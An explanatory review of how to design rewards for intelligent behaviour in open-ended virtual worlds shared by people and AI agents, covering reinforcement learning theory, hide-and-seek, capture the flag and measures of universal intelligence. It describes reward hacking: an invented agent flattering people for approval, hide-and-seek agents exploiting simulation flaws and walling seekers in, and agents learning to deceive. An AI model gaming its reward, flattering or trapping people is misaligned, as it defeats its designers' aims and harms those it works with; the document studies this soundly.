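# Designing rewards for intelligent behaviour in open-ended virtual worlds shared by people and AI agents

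## Why intelligent behaviour is hard to reward in a shared world

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to get more reward. Researchers have used this method to make programs that play Go, chess and StarCraft II at human level or above, and they now use it on large language models, but in every case somebody first had to decide what the reward would be.

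Rewards are easy to choose for a board game: one point for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a draw. They are much harder to choose for a virtual world like Minecraft, the block-building game, where players decide for themselves what to do, and harder still when people and AI agents act in the same world at the same time and interfere with each other. To reward intelligent behaviour there, a designer needs a measure that rises when behaviour becomes more intelligent and not otherwise, but nobody agrees on what that measure is.

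### How an agent learns from reward

Training runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything that affects what happens next. On an island, the state would include where everybody stands, what they carry and which trees remain. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions. In practice, agents rarely see the whole state. A player in a maze, for example, sees only the corridor ahead and has to act on that.

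The reward for a single step is a poor guide, because a good move may cost something now and pay later. So training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, usually with later rewards counted for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a prize of 1 that the agent reaches after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

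The discount factor sets how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. Murphy estimates that in an environment that updates ten times a second, a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of two seconds. To extend the horizon to an hour at the same update rate, a designer would need a factor of about 0.99997, and the learning algorithm would then have to identify which of 36,000 actions earned the reward at the end.

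The method rests on the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, which holds that whatever people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. If it is true, a suitable reward exists for every goal, but the designer still has to find it. This can take some care even for simple tasks. Murphy gives the example of telling an agent to shear a sheep for its wool in Minecraft. A single moment of the game may not show whether the agent has done it, so the reward has to depend on a stretch of the game's history.

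### Several participants at once

When an agent shares a world with another participant, its actions alone no longer determine what happens. The standard model for this is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each participant, and a rule for how everyone's combined actions change the state. Each participant also has a separate reward function. These functions may conflict, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its definition, or coincide, as in a team. In a world without fixed sides, they will often partly conflict and partly coincide.

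What changes most is the return. In the formulation of *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, the expected return of participant i depends on the joint policy, that is, on the policies of all N participants taken together:

Vⁱ(s) = E[ r₀ⁱ + γr₁ⁱ + γ²r₂ⁱ + … | s, π¹, π², …, πᴺ ]

Here s is the starting state, E is the average over chance, and each π is one participant's policy. An agent can keep its own policy unchanged and still receive less reward because another participant changed theirs. If the others are learning too, they change their policies constantly, and behaviour that earned a high reward may earn a low one a few days later.

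Theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. At least one always exists in games with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. There may be several, and an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. For example, if every agent on an island earns reward for holding wood, it can be an equilibrium for all of them to hoard it.

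Reward functions describe people less well than they describe AI agents. A designer writes an agent's reward function, and anyone with the code can read it, whereas a person's aims are not written down and may change within a few hours.

Terao, Sagara and colleagues (2026), in *EMIP*, describe one such world, a research platform built on top of Minecraft. Several people and several agents connect to it over the internet, and they can talk over one another by voice while they work. They can also carry an object together, so that each carrier's steps move it for the others. An experimenter can speed up the game's clock but not the people, and Terao and colleagues list human response times among the limits on how fast an experiment runs. This matters for reward because reinforcement learning can need an enormous number of attempts, and attempts that involve people have to run at human speed.

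According to *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for experiments with people and agents together, most benchmarks stress what an AI system achieves in isolation and neglect how it interacts with people. Performance in isolation is easier to measure than interaction with people.

### What makes a world open-ended

As a working definition, an open-ended world has no fixed task or final state, and new goals and situations keep arising in it. Researchers have tried to define the term more exactly, but they don't agree on how.

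The least demanding definition of open-endedness, from *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), is that a process is open-ended for an observer if, however long they have watched, it will still produce something new to them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) requires a system's output to be both novel and learnable. Output is novel if, however much the observer has seen, something later will be harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the history improves the observer's predictions. A television showing static does not qualify, because once the viewer realises the picture is random, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels does not qualify either, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

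Under this definition, novelty depends largely on the observer. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) compares several definitions and adopts this one, while acknowledging that it makes novelty subjective. Hughes and colleagues treat people as the most important observers. They also accept that a world can stop producing novelty. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, stopped showing much new behaviour after about a month of training. People in the world may delay this, since they bring in projects that its designers did not specify.

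Rewarding novelty and learnability does not ensure that an agent gets better at anything. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent could keep producing new and learnable policies without ever acquiring information that improves its performance. They instead define open-endedness in terms of reward. For each level of expected reward, they consider the minimum amount of information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that reaches it. The environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards for which that amount grows in proportion to time. An environment with a fixed set of n actions cannot be open-ended, because identifying any one of them takes at most log n units of information. Rewards can have an upper limit, however, and Zhu and Van Roy construct an open-ended environment in which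 every reward is either 0 or 1.

Their proofs cover only bandits, the simplest reinforcement learning problems, in which actions don't change the world and nobody else is present. A more serious limit for reward design is that the definition takes the reward as given. A designer could use it to check whether a particular reward leaves room for endless improvement, but not to decide which reward to give.

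There is also some evidence that no fixed reward will keep working in such a world. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, points out that goals in such environments emerge from within the participants and shift with their surroundings. Bailey simulated a small ecosystem whose inhabitants revised their own reward functions, and they abandoned a behaviour that had earned reward at first but later harmed them. Designers may not want agents to change their own rewards, however. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, found that even a comprehensive fixed scoring system for creative writing and role-play does not stay reliable while the policy learns to optimise it. Those were text tasks, and a shared world adds other participants who are also changing.

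### The aim, the reward and the test

People use the word "objective" for three things. The aim is what the designer wants, the reward is the number the agent receives in training, and the test is what someone measures afterwards to see how the training went.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an imaginary engineer, Alice, to show how a reward can fail to capture what its designer wants. Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid destroying itself. She writes a reward that favours quick routes and dirt paths, and it produces the behaviour she wants in the world of grass and dirt where she develops it. When the robot later encounters lava, it drives straight through because her reward contains no penalty for lava.

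The reward Alice wrote and the reward she meant lead to the same behaviour in the training world, so she could find the difference only by testing the robot somewhere else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a written reward is best treated as evidence of what the designer wants, valid for the setting the designer had in mind. In a shared world, the thing missing from training, like the lava in Alice's case, is often a person with habits that nobody in training had.

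A designer can also deliberately reward something other than the goal, because an agent with limited time and information sometimes gets closer to that goal by pursuing another one. Animals can't measure the nutritional value of most foods, but they do reasonably well by seeking certain tastes. A measurable stand-in like taste is called a proxy, and it can easily stop serving the original goal. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them while losing the game.

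The designer needs to test the agent with a different measure from the reward used in training. If the two are the same, a high score shows only that the agent learned to raise that score, which it could do without behaving intelligently.

### An hour on an island

The following example is invented. Two people and three agents spend an hour on an island. A river runs through it, and the better trees stand on the far bank. Agent A uses all its wood to build a bridge. Agent B gathers wood and keeps it. Agent C gathers a little, then spends most of the hour chatting with the two people and flattering them. The people can give any agent a mark of approval or disapproval whenever they like. At the end of the hour the tally looks like this:

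| Agent | Wood held | Approval marks (net) | New kinds of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the bridge-builder | 0 | +3 | 1 |
| B, the hoarder | 60 | −1 | 0 |
| C, the flatterer | 10 | +5 | 0 |

If wood is the reward, B had the best hour. If approval is the reward, C did, and if novelty is, A did.

Why not add the columns up? With raw numbers A gets 4, B gets 59 and C gets 15, so B wins, for no better reason than that wood comes in large quantities. It seems fairer to divide each column by its highest entry first. Then A scores 0 + 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, C scores about 1.17 and B scores 0.8, and the bridge-builder comes out on top. But count wood twice and B leads A by 1.8 to 1.6. Count approval three times instead and C leads A by about 3.17 to 2.8. Whoever sets the weights picks the winner, and the arithmetic offers no help in setting them. (Nor does it help with the approval column if the two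 people disagree about C.)

Most readers probably feel that A behaved most intelligently, but that feeling is hard to turn into a rule because "intelligent" covers many different abilities. Each agent showed some of them. B gathered efficiently, C understood its companions well, and A noticed what the island lacked. Terao and colleagues want their platform to include exploration, resource collection, construction and tasks in which participants divide up roles, and an agent could be excellent at one of these and very bad at another.

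Delay also makes A's work hard to reward. Suppose the people first cross the bridge twenty minutes after A lays the last plank. With one step per second and a discount factor of 0.99, A's reward from that crossing is worth about six millionths of its undiscounted value at the moment A finishes building. If they first cross the next morning, the hour has ended and A earns nothing from the crossing.

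The benefits of one participant's work also go to others. If B crosses A's bridge and cuts forty of its sixty pieces of wood on the far bank, a reward for wood credits B for work that was partly A's.

A second session will go differently. The people may have noticed that C praises everything and stopped giving marks for it. B may have learned to wait for somebody else to build. If the first bridge still stands, a second one earns A nothing for novelty and probably not much approval. Even if all three behaved just as before, their scores could be quite different.

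The scores so far have only ranked an hour that already happened. A flawed score does more harm in training, because training changes the agents to increase it. If all three agents were rewarded for wood for a thousand hours, they may strip the island bare, and if they were rewarded for approval, they may compete in flattery. The novelty score, which ranked the bridge well, would also give A just as much reward for a series of odd little towers that nobody needs, provided each was a new kind of tower.

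Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes it, the agent raises its score by exploiting something the measure leaves out or gets wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect more, and a racing boat in a video game that circles for points and never finishes the race. Both have simple jobs, so an observer can easily see that something has gone wrong. An agent that flatters people is harder to catch, because the people it flatters also rate it.

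A separate test would help. The designer could put each agent on a new island with two people who have never met it, and count how many of their own projects those people finish. The agent that flatters people and the one that builds towers would probably both do badly. But the count also reflects someone's choice about what matters, and once the designer trains agents on it, it becomes another reward they can exploit.

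Six views compete on where the reward should come from:

- Reward winning or surviving, in a world demanding enough that intelligence pays.
- Define intelligence exactly, measure it, and reward the measurement.
- Reward agents for meeting what is new to them and learning from it.
- Let the people in the world give the reward.
- Let an AI model set the tasks and judge the results.
- Reward agents for how they treat the other participants.

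## The view that winning or surviving is reward enough

One way to deal with the island problem is to reward something simple, such as winning a game or staying alive, and put the effort into designing the world rather than finding a measure of intelligence. If the world is demanding enough, an agent will have to behave intelligently to earn much reward.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) give the fullest argument for this view in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of their examples is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about them. Memory and deception need no separate reward, because a squirrel that lacked them would go hungry.

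"Reward is enough" also suggests that the choice of reward matters surprisingly little. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and even build a corporation that collects pebbles.

Part of this argument is close to true by definition. If mastering a world requires social intelligence, then an agent that masters it has social intelligence. The bolder part is a conjecture that agents learning by trial and error will in practice master such a world. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

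The main evidence offered for this view is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned all of them from this one reward. When its developers applied the same method to chess, it learned a different set of skills suited to that game.

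To an agent in a shared world, the other participants are part of the environment. An agent that can predict and influence people will usually earn more reward than one that can't, so it has a reason to learn how. That reason applies whether it influences them by helping or by deceiving, as the squirrel does. The argument therefore gives us grounds to expect capable agents, but very little reason to think people would want to share a world with them.

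### Where the difficulty comes from

If intelligence comes from a demanding world, somebody has to build that world, and an agent may run out of things to learn from it. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, illustrate this with a one-player version of Go. The player tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place them along the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones makes the game hard enough to have occupied people for thousands of years.

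In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a designer arranges so that an agent learns step by step. In an autocurriculum, the learners create this sequence for each other. When one player finds a strategy that beats the other, the losing player's old policy stops earning reward. That player then learns a counter-strategy, which gives the first player a new problem. Neither player needs a reward for exploring, because as each pursues its own reward, the other's progress keeps pushing it into situations it hasn't met before.

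The usual way to set this up is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent is always about as good as the agent, so the agent neither wins nor loses every game.

Cooperation can create new problems too. If herders share a pasture, each gains by grazing more animals, but all lose if the grass dies. They might agree to punish anyone who overgrazes, but punishing takes effort and each herder would rather leave it to the others. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one social problem tends to create another, so a society may never run out of such problems.

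An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies without the agents getting better at anything. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a population may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Agents in self-play can fall into a similar cycle if they forget how to beat their old versions, so successful systems usually train against many older policies as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues list whether autocurricula can supply enough variety as an open question.

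### Hide-and-seek

The best-known test of the idea is OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Up to three hiders and up to three seekers play in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each step, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite, and neither team is rewarded for using the boxes or ramps. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers can't move and nobody gets any reward, so the hiders have time to prepare.

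At first the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to push boxes together into shelters and lock them in place. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to climb in with a ramp. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building anything.

The researchers expected the contest to end there, but by 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

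Box surfing, as the researchers named it, worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The paper presents this strategy, the fifth of six, as evidence of growing skill, but it also exploits a flaw in the physics. The technology site Packt Hub lists other exploits. Hiders found a way to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers found that running a ramp into a wall at the right angle launched them into the air. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Even with a very simple reward, Baker and colleagues had to add a penalty of −10 for agents that strayed too far outside the arena.

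The view relies mostly on the world to produce intelligent behaviour, and the experiment supports that part of it. With random walls, all six strategies appeared even when one hider faced one seeker and all the boxes had a fixed shape. Without walls, the full teams reached only four strategies, and a single hider and seeker reached two, with the hider running around using a box as a shield.

But the agents had trouble using their skills elsewhere. Baker and colleagues gave them some further training on each of five new tasks in the same kind of arena, and compared them with agents that had never played hide-and-seek. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the tasks. On another, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from random weights and ended up no better, even though they had already built millions of shelters. The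 researchers think the skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse.

A variant of the game is more worrying for a world with people in it. The seekers earned reward by collecting food, and the hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This was a very effective way to earn the reward, and an agent with the same reward in a shared world would have the same reason to trap a person.

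### Capture the flag

DeepMind tested a similar idea in a game where agents also had to work with people. In capture the flag, two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home, and tagging an opponent sends that player back to their own base. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play it in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens and the game's points, and each match used a different map.

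Agents trained by self-play with winning as their only reward learned nothing. Each player takes 4,500 actions in a five-minute match, and the result gives almost no clue as to which of them helped. The game also awards points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, but points are only a proxy for winning, and somebody has to decide how much each event is worth.

The researchers left that to a form of evolution. They trained 30 agents at once, and each had its own table of values for the 13 kinds of event that earn points. The training worked at two levels:

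- Reinforcement learning changed an agent's policy to maximise E[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)], where ρₜ is the event at step t and w(ρₜ) is the value in that agent's table.
- Selection changed the table w to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins.

From time to time the system compared two agents. If one was clearly weaker, the system replaced its policy and table with copies of the stronger agent's, then occasionally raised or lowered an inherited value by 20%. Early in training, the agents put a high value on picking up the opponents' flag. Later they valued this less, and put about twice as much value as before on tagging opponents and preventing them from scoring.

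Forty people with experience of such games then played in randomly mixed teams with and against the agents. Nobody told them which players were agents, and they weren't allowed to communicate. A team of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per match than a team of two agents. Two professional games testers could win consistently on one fixed map after six hours of practice, by drawing maps, studying the agents' preferred routes and talking to each other to coordinate. When the map changed every match, they won only 25% of the time, even after twelve hours of practice.

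Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and far more accurate tagging. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) therefore trained new agents with a built-in delay of about a quarter of a second. Strong human players still won only 21% of their matches against these agents.

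In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to put such agents in a shared world, since the agents weren't rewarded for being pleasant teammates. But the players couldn't talk and both wanted the same flag, so they had little to disagree about. In games that need closer coordination, agents trained only with each other often do badly with people.

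Jaderberg and colleagues selected between agents by whether their team won or lost. The learning within each agent relied on 13 kinds of event that the game's makers had already picked out as worth counting, so the paper's description of the agents as learning from a single signal per match is true only of the selection. An open-ended world has no such list of events.

### Many goals, or only survival

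An agent that plays one game very well may be helpless in the next. For XLand, a large space of three-dimensional games with up to three players, DeepMind kept the reward simple and varied the goal. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built each goal out of yes-or-no statements about the world, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent is near the yellow cube". A goal is a list of options, and each option is a set of statements that must all be true at once. The reward at each step is

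r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if statement j of option i is true in state s, and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only if every statement in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if any option is satisfied. Each player sees its own goal but not the others', and the goals may conflict, coincide or have nothing to do with each other.

Adding up rewards across games can be misleading, even though the reward at each step is always 0 or 1, because some games are much harder than others. A player in an easy game might satisfy its goal for 800 of the 900 steps, while in a closely contested game 40 might be a very good result. Suppose one agent scores 800 and 0 in these two games and another scores 700 and 40. The first agent has the higher total, although it never satisfies its goal in the second game.

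Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the score on each task by a good score for that task, then looked at percentiles across all tasks. If an agent's tenth percentile is 0.3, it reaches at least 30% of a good score on nine tasks out of ten. A new generation of agents counts as progress if it raises the percentiles, including the low ones, which reflect the tasks where agents fail. The standard for a good score also rises from one generation to the next as agents improve.

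After training, the agents could earn some reward in every test game that people can solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag they had not trained on. Earning some reward only requires satisfying the goal for one step, but reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks was not enough to achieve even this. The system had to keep generating new tasks suited to the agents' current abilities, so the simple reward depended on an elaborate process for choosing tasks.

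Neural MMO, which Joseph Suarez and colleagues introduced in 2019, is closer to the idea of rewarding survival. It imitates online role-playing games in which many players share one map. The agents look for food and water, can attack each other, and learn to stay alive. The experiments put up to 128 agents in the world at once. Agents from larger populations explored more of the map and did better when the researchers put groups together in the same world. Separate populations also settled in different areas to avoid competition.

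These are sensible ways to survive, but they are far less sophisticated than the squirrel's bluffing, let alone the pebble corporation. One explanation is that surviving in that world didn't require more. In 2023, the second version of Neural MMO added a system that lets researchers define goals and rewards other than survival.

### Language models that play games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *SPIRAL*. They trained models by having them play against themselves at noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. The only reward was for the result of the game, as with AlphaZero. They then tested the models on eight sets of problems in mathematics and general reasoning that had not appeared in the training. The average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

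The study also compared different opponents under the same reward, which makes it a fairly direct test of autocurricula. Against an opponent that moved at random, training collapsed. Against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the agent's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play, apparently because it had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the agent's win rate stayed between 50% and 53% because the opponent improved just as fast, so a designer could not have told from the reward alone that the agent was learning.

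Win-or-lose rewards were not quite enough here either. The player who moves first in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so some wins come more from moving first than from good play. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting from each result the average for that game and playing position. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 instead of 1, and a draw as −0.4 instead of 0. Without the correction, the models' written reasoning before each move gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their scores on the reasoning tests fell.

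The gain of 10.5 points should be interpreted cautiously. The model had learned from a great deal of human text before it played any games. Training it to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model produced about half as large a gain, raising its average to 39.7%. A model that already had extensive training in reasoning gained only 1.4 points from self-play.

*Stratagem* (2026) raises the same worry as the shelter test in hide-and-seek. A model rewarded only for the final result may learn rules, such as "King beats Queen", that are useful only in one game. *Stratagem* changes how much each game counts in training to favour reasoning that transfers, and this improved results in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. The method departs from the idea that winning is enough, because the designer now rewards some ways of winning more than others. *GameSmith* (2026) instead supplies more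 games, using synthesised ones to scale up self-play.

### Whether one number can express the goal

Several critics have asked whether a reward can express what a designer wants. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be written as a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent keeps coming to two forks in a path, and the designer is happy if it always turns left or always turns right, but not if it mixes them. If both habits earn the highest possible return, then both turns must be best choices at each fork. An agent that turns left at one fork and right at the other therefore also earns the highest return, and no Markov reward can prevent this.

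The designer can avoid the problem by recording the agent's first turn as part of the state. Silver and colleagues also define the environment, including its reward signal, as able to depend on the whole history, so the result weakens their argument less than it might seem to. Two of Silver's colleagues, Precup and Singh, also co-wrote the proof.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward can express a designer's preferences. The preferences must meet five conditions, and the first four are the standard ones from expected utility theory. The designer can compare any two outcomes, doesn't prefer them in a circle, doesn't change a preference when both options are mixed with the same chance of something else, and doesn't regard any outcome as so good or bad that no odds could offset it. The fifth is that putting the same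 experience before two different futures must shrink the difference in value between them by a factor that doesn't depend on the futures.

One person might roughly meet these conditions, but a group often won't. The two people on the island who disagree about the flatterer have no shared ranking of the agents until somebody decides how much each person's opinion counts.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied to Silver and colleagues that intelligent agents often have several conflicting objectives and should keep a separate score for each. Silver and colleagues had said that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but maximising a weighted sum is known to rule out some balanced policies. Suppose one policy on the island earns 10 for wood and 0 for approval, another earns 0 and 10, and a balanced one earns 4 and 4. If wood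 has weight w and approval 1 − w, the three totals are 10w, 10 − 10w and 4. The larger of the first two is always at least 5, so the balanced policy never has the highest total.

The designer could instead reward the lower of the two scores, and then the balanced policy wins by 4 to 0. That is also a single number, so the example is an argument only against weighted sums. Vamplew and colleagues make a better argument: if people on the island later come to care more about approval than wood, an agent that has learned only the combined score can't easily adjust, whereas one that has kept separate scores can.

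None of this refutes the main claim of *Reward is enough*. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing a reward, from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about expressing goals. A pebble collector could become extremely intelligent even if no reward could express what its designer wanted. But most designers of a shared world also want an agent to do particular things and not others, and for that they need a reward that expresses their goal.

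### How much evolution proves

The best evidence that a simple goal can lead to general intelligence is that this seems to have happened in evolution. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. Humans have language and mathematics, although nobody rewarded our ancestors for either.

This shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not that it is likely to. Most of the enormous number of species it has produced, including bacteria, survive well without anything like human intelligence. The fact that intelligence evolved on our planet is also weak evidence of how often it would evolve, because we could not be here to ask the question if it hadn't.

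Competition doesn't seem to fully explain human inventiveness either. Leibo and colleagues point out that other animals also compete and cooperate, and ask why other apes did not accumulate inventions as people did. They suggest that people have an exceptionally long cultural memory. People copy each other accurately and pass on what works, so they can build on old inventions instead of losing them and repeating the same steps. If that is right, a designer who copies only the competition leaves out an important part of how people came to accumulate inventions.

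Evolution's goal was also less simple in practice than it sounds, because animals pursue proxies for reproductive success, such as food and the avoidance of pain. Evolution took an immense number of lives and deaths to arrive at these proxies. Capture the flag repeated this on a small scale, with winning as the outer goal and an evolved table of smaller rewards from which the agents learned.

Evolution is the only known case of a simple reward alone producing general intelligence. The experiments in Go, hide-and-seek and capture the flag add some support, because competition under a simple reward repeatedly produced skills that nobody had specified. But each game produced only the skills it required, and Baker and colleagues expect that agents in hide-and-seek would not go beyond its six strategies without a richer environment.

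Silver and colleagues deliberately leave open which environment would produce which abilities, but answering that question is most of a designer's task. The island may not be demanding enough to make agents intelligent, and it has no contest to win, such as capture the flag. If the designer makes the island more demanding by having agents compete for scarce wood, the agents will also be competing with people who want wood.

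## The view that intelligence can be defined and measured directly

Silver and colleagues left open which environments would make an agent intelligent. A designer could try to avoid choosing among them by scoring the agent in every possible environment. If this score measured intelligence exactly, the designer could use it as the reward instead of proxies such as wood or approval.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way to measure intelligence directly. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and found that many describe an individual pursuing goals in surroundings it doesn't fully know. They summarised intelligence as measuring "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned this definition into a formula.

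### A score over every environment

The universal intelligence of an agent with policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ (mu) is an environment, including its rule for giving reward. An island that pays for wood and the same island paying for bridges count as two environments.
- Σ means that the formula adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
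- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent earns in that environment on average. There is no discount factor, because any fixed factor limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.
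- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so the formula can't count them all equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

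*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The designer of a shared world has little reason to care most about the simplest environments, because the agents will live among people, who are extremely complicated.

The formula rewards breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it could only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher.

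Averaging over many environments also reduces the role of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes earns the player the note, so by the 13th any sensible player says yes, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who misses the pattern might say no and live. A reward for survival in this one game would favour the less intelligent player. Universal intelligence gives more weight to simpler games in which yes always earns money.

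### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, while agent 2 earns 0.5 and 1.0.

Agent 1: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2 ≈ 0.119

Agent 2: 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1.0 ≈ 0.094

Agent 1 is ahead. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K is always relative to a particular theoretical computer, called the reference machine. Another machine might have a short command for the second environment and none for the first, making the complexities 5 and 3. Agent 1 then scores 0.053 and agent 2 scores 0.141, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent behaves any differently.

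Legg and Hutter reply that the choice of machine makes little difference. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to K. They expect the program to be short for reasonable machines. But a small change in K can change the weights a lot. Two bits changed the weights in the example by a factor of four, and ten bits would change them by a factor of about a thousand.

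Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, acknowledge that nobody has managed to define a "natural" reference machine. They point out that in pure prediction, forecasts stop depending on the choice of machine once there is enough data. But an agent that acts may never get that data, since its own choices determine what it sees.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. Legg and Hutter later derived their measure from the theory behind AIXI, so AIXI gets the highest possible score when the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. When the measure uses a different one, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.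 Any policy that a computer can carry out, including standing still forever, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to favour it.

The choice of machine also affects how AIXI behaves, because AIXI uses the same weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes "dogmatic" beliefs under which AIXI follows any chosen policy, as long as the rewards it expects don't fall too close to zero. AIXI believes it would probably get no more reward if it departed from the policy, so it never does and never learns that this belief is wrong.

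Theorists built these machines to make a point, and no sensible designer would choose them. But the mathematics doesn't determine which machine to choose instead. Whoever chooses it has the same kind of influence as whoever set the weights for wood, approval and novelty on the island.

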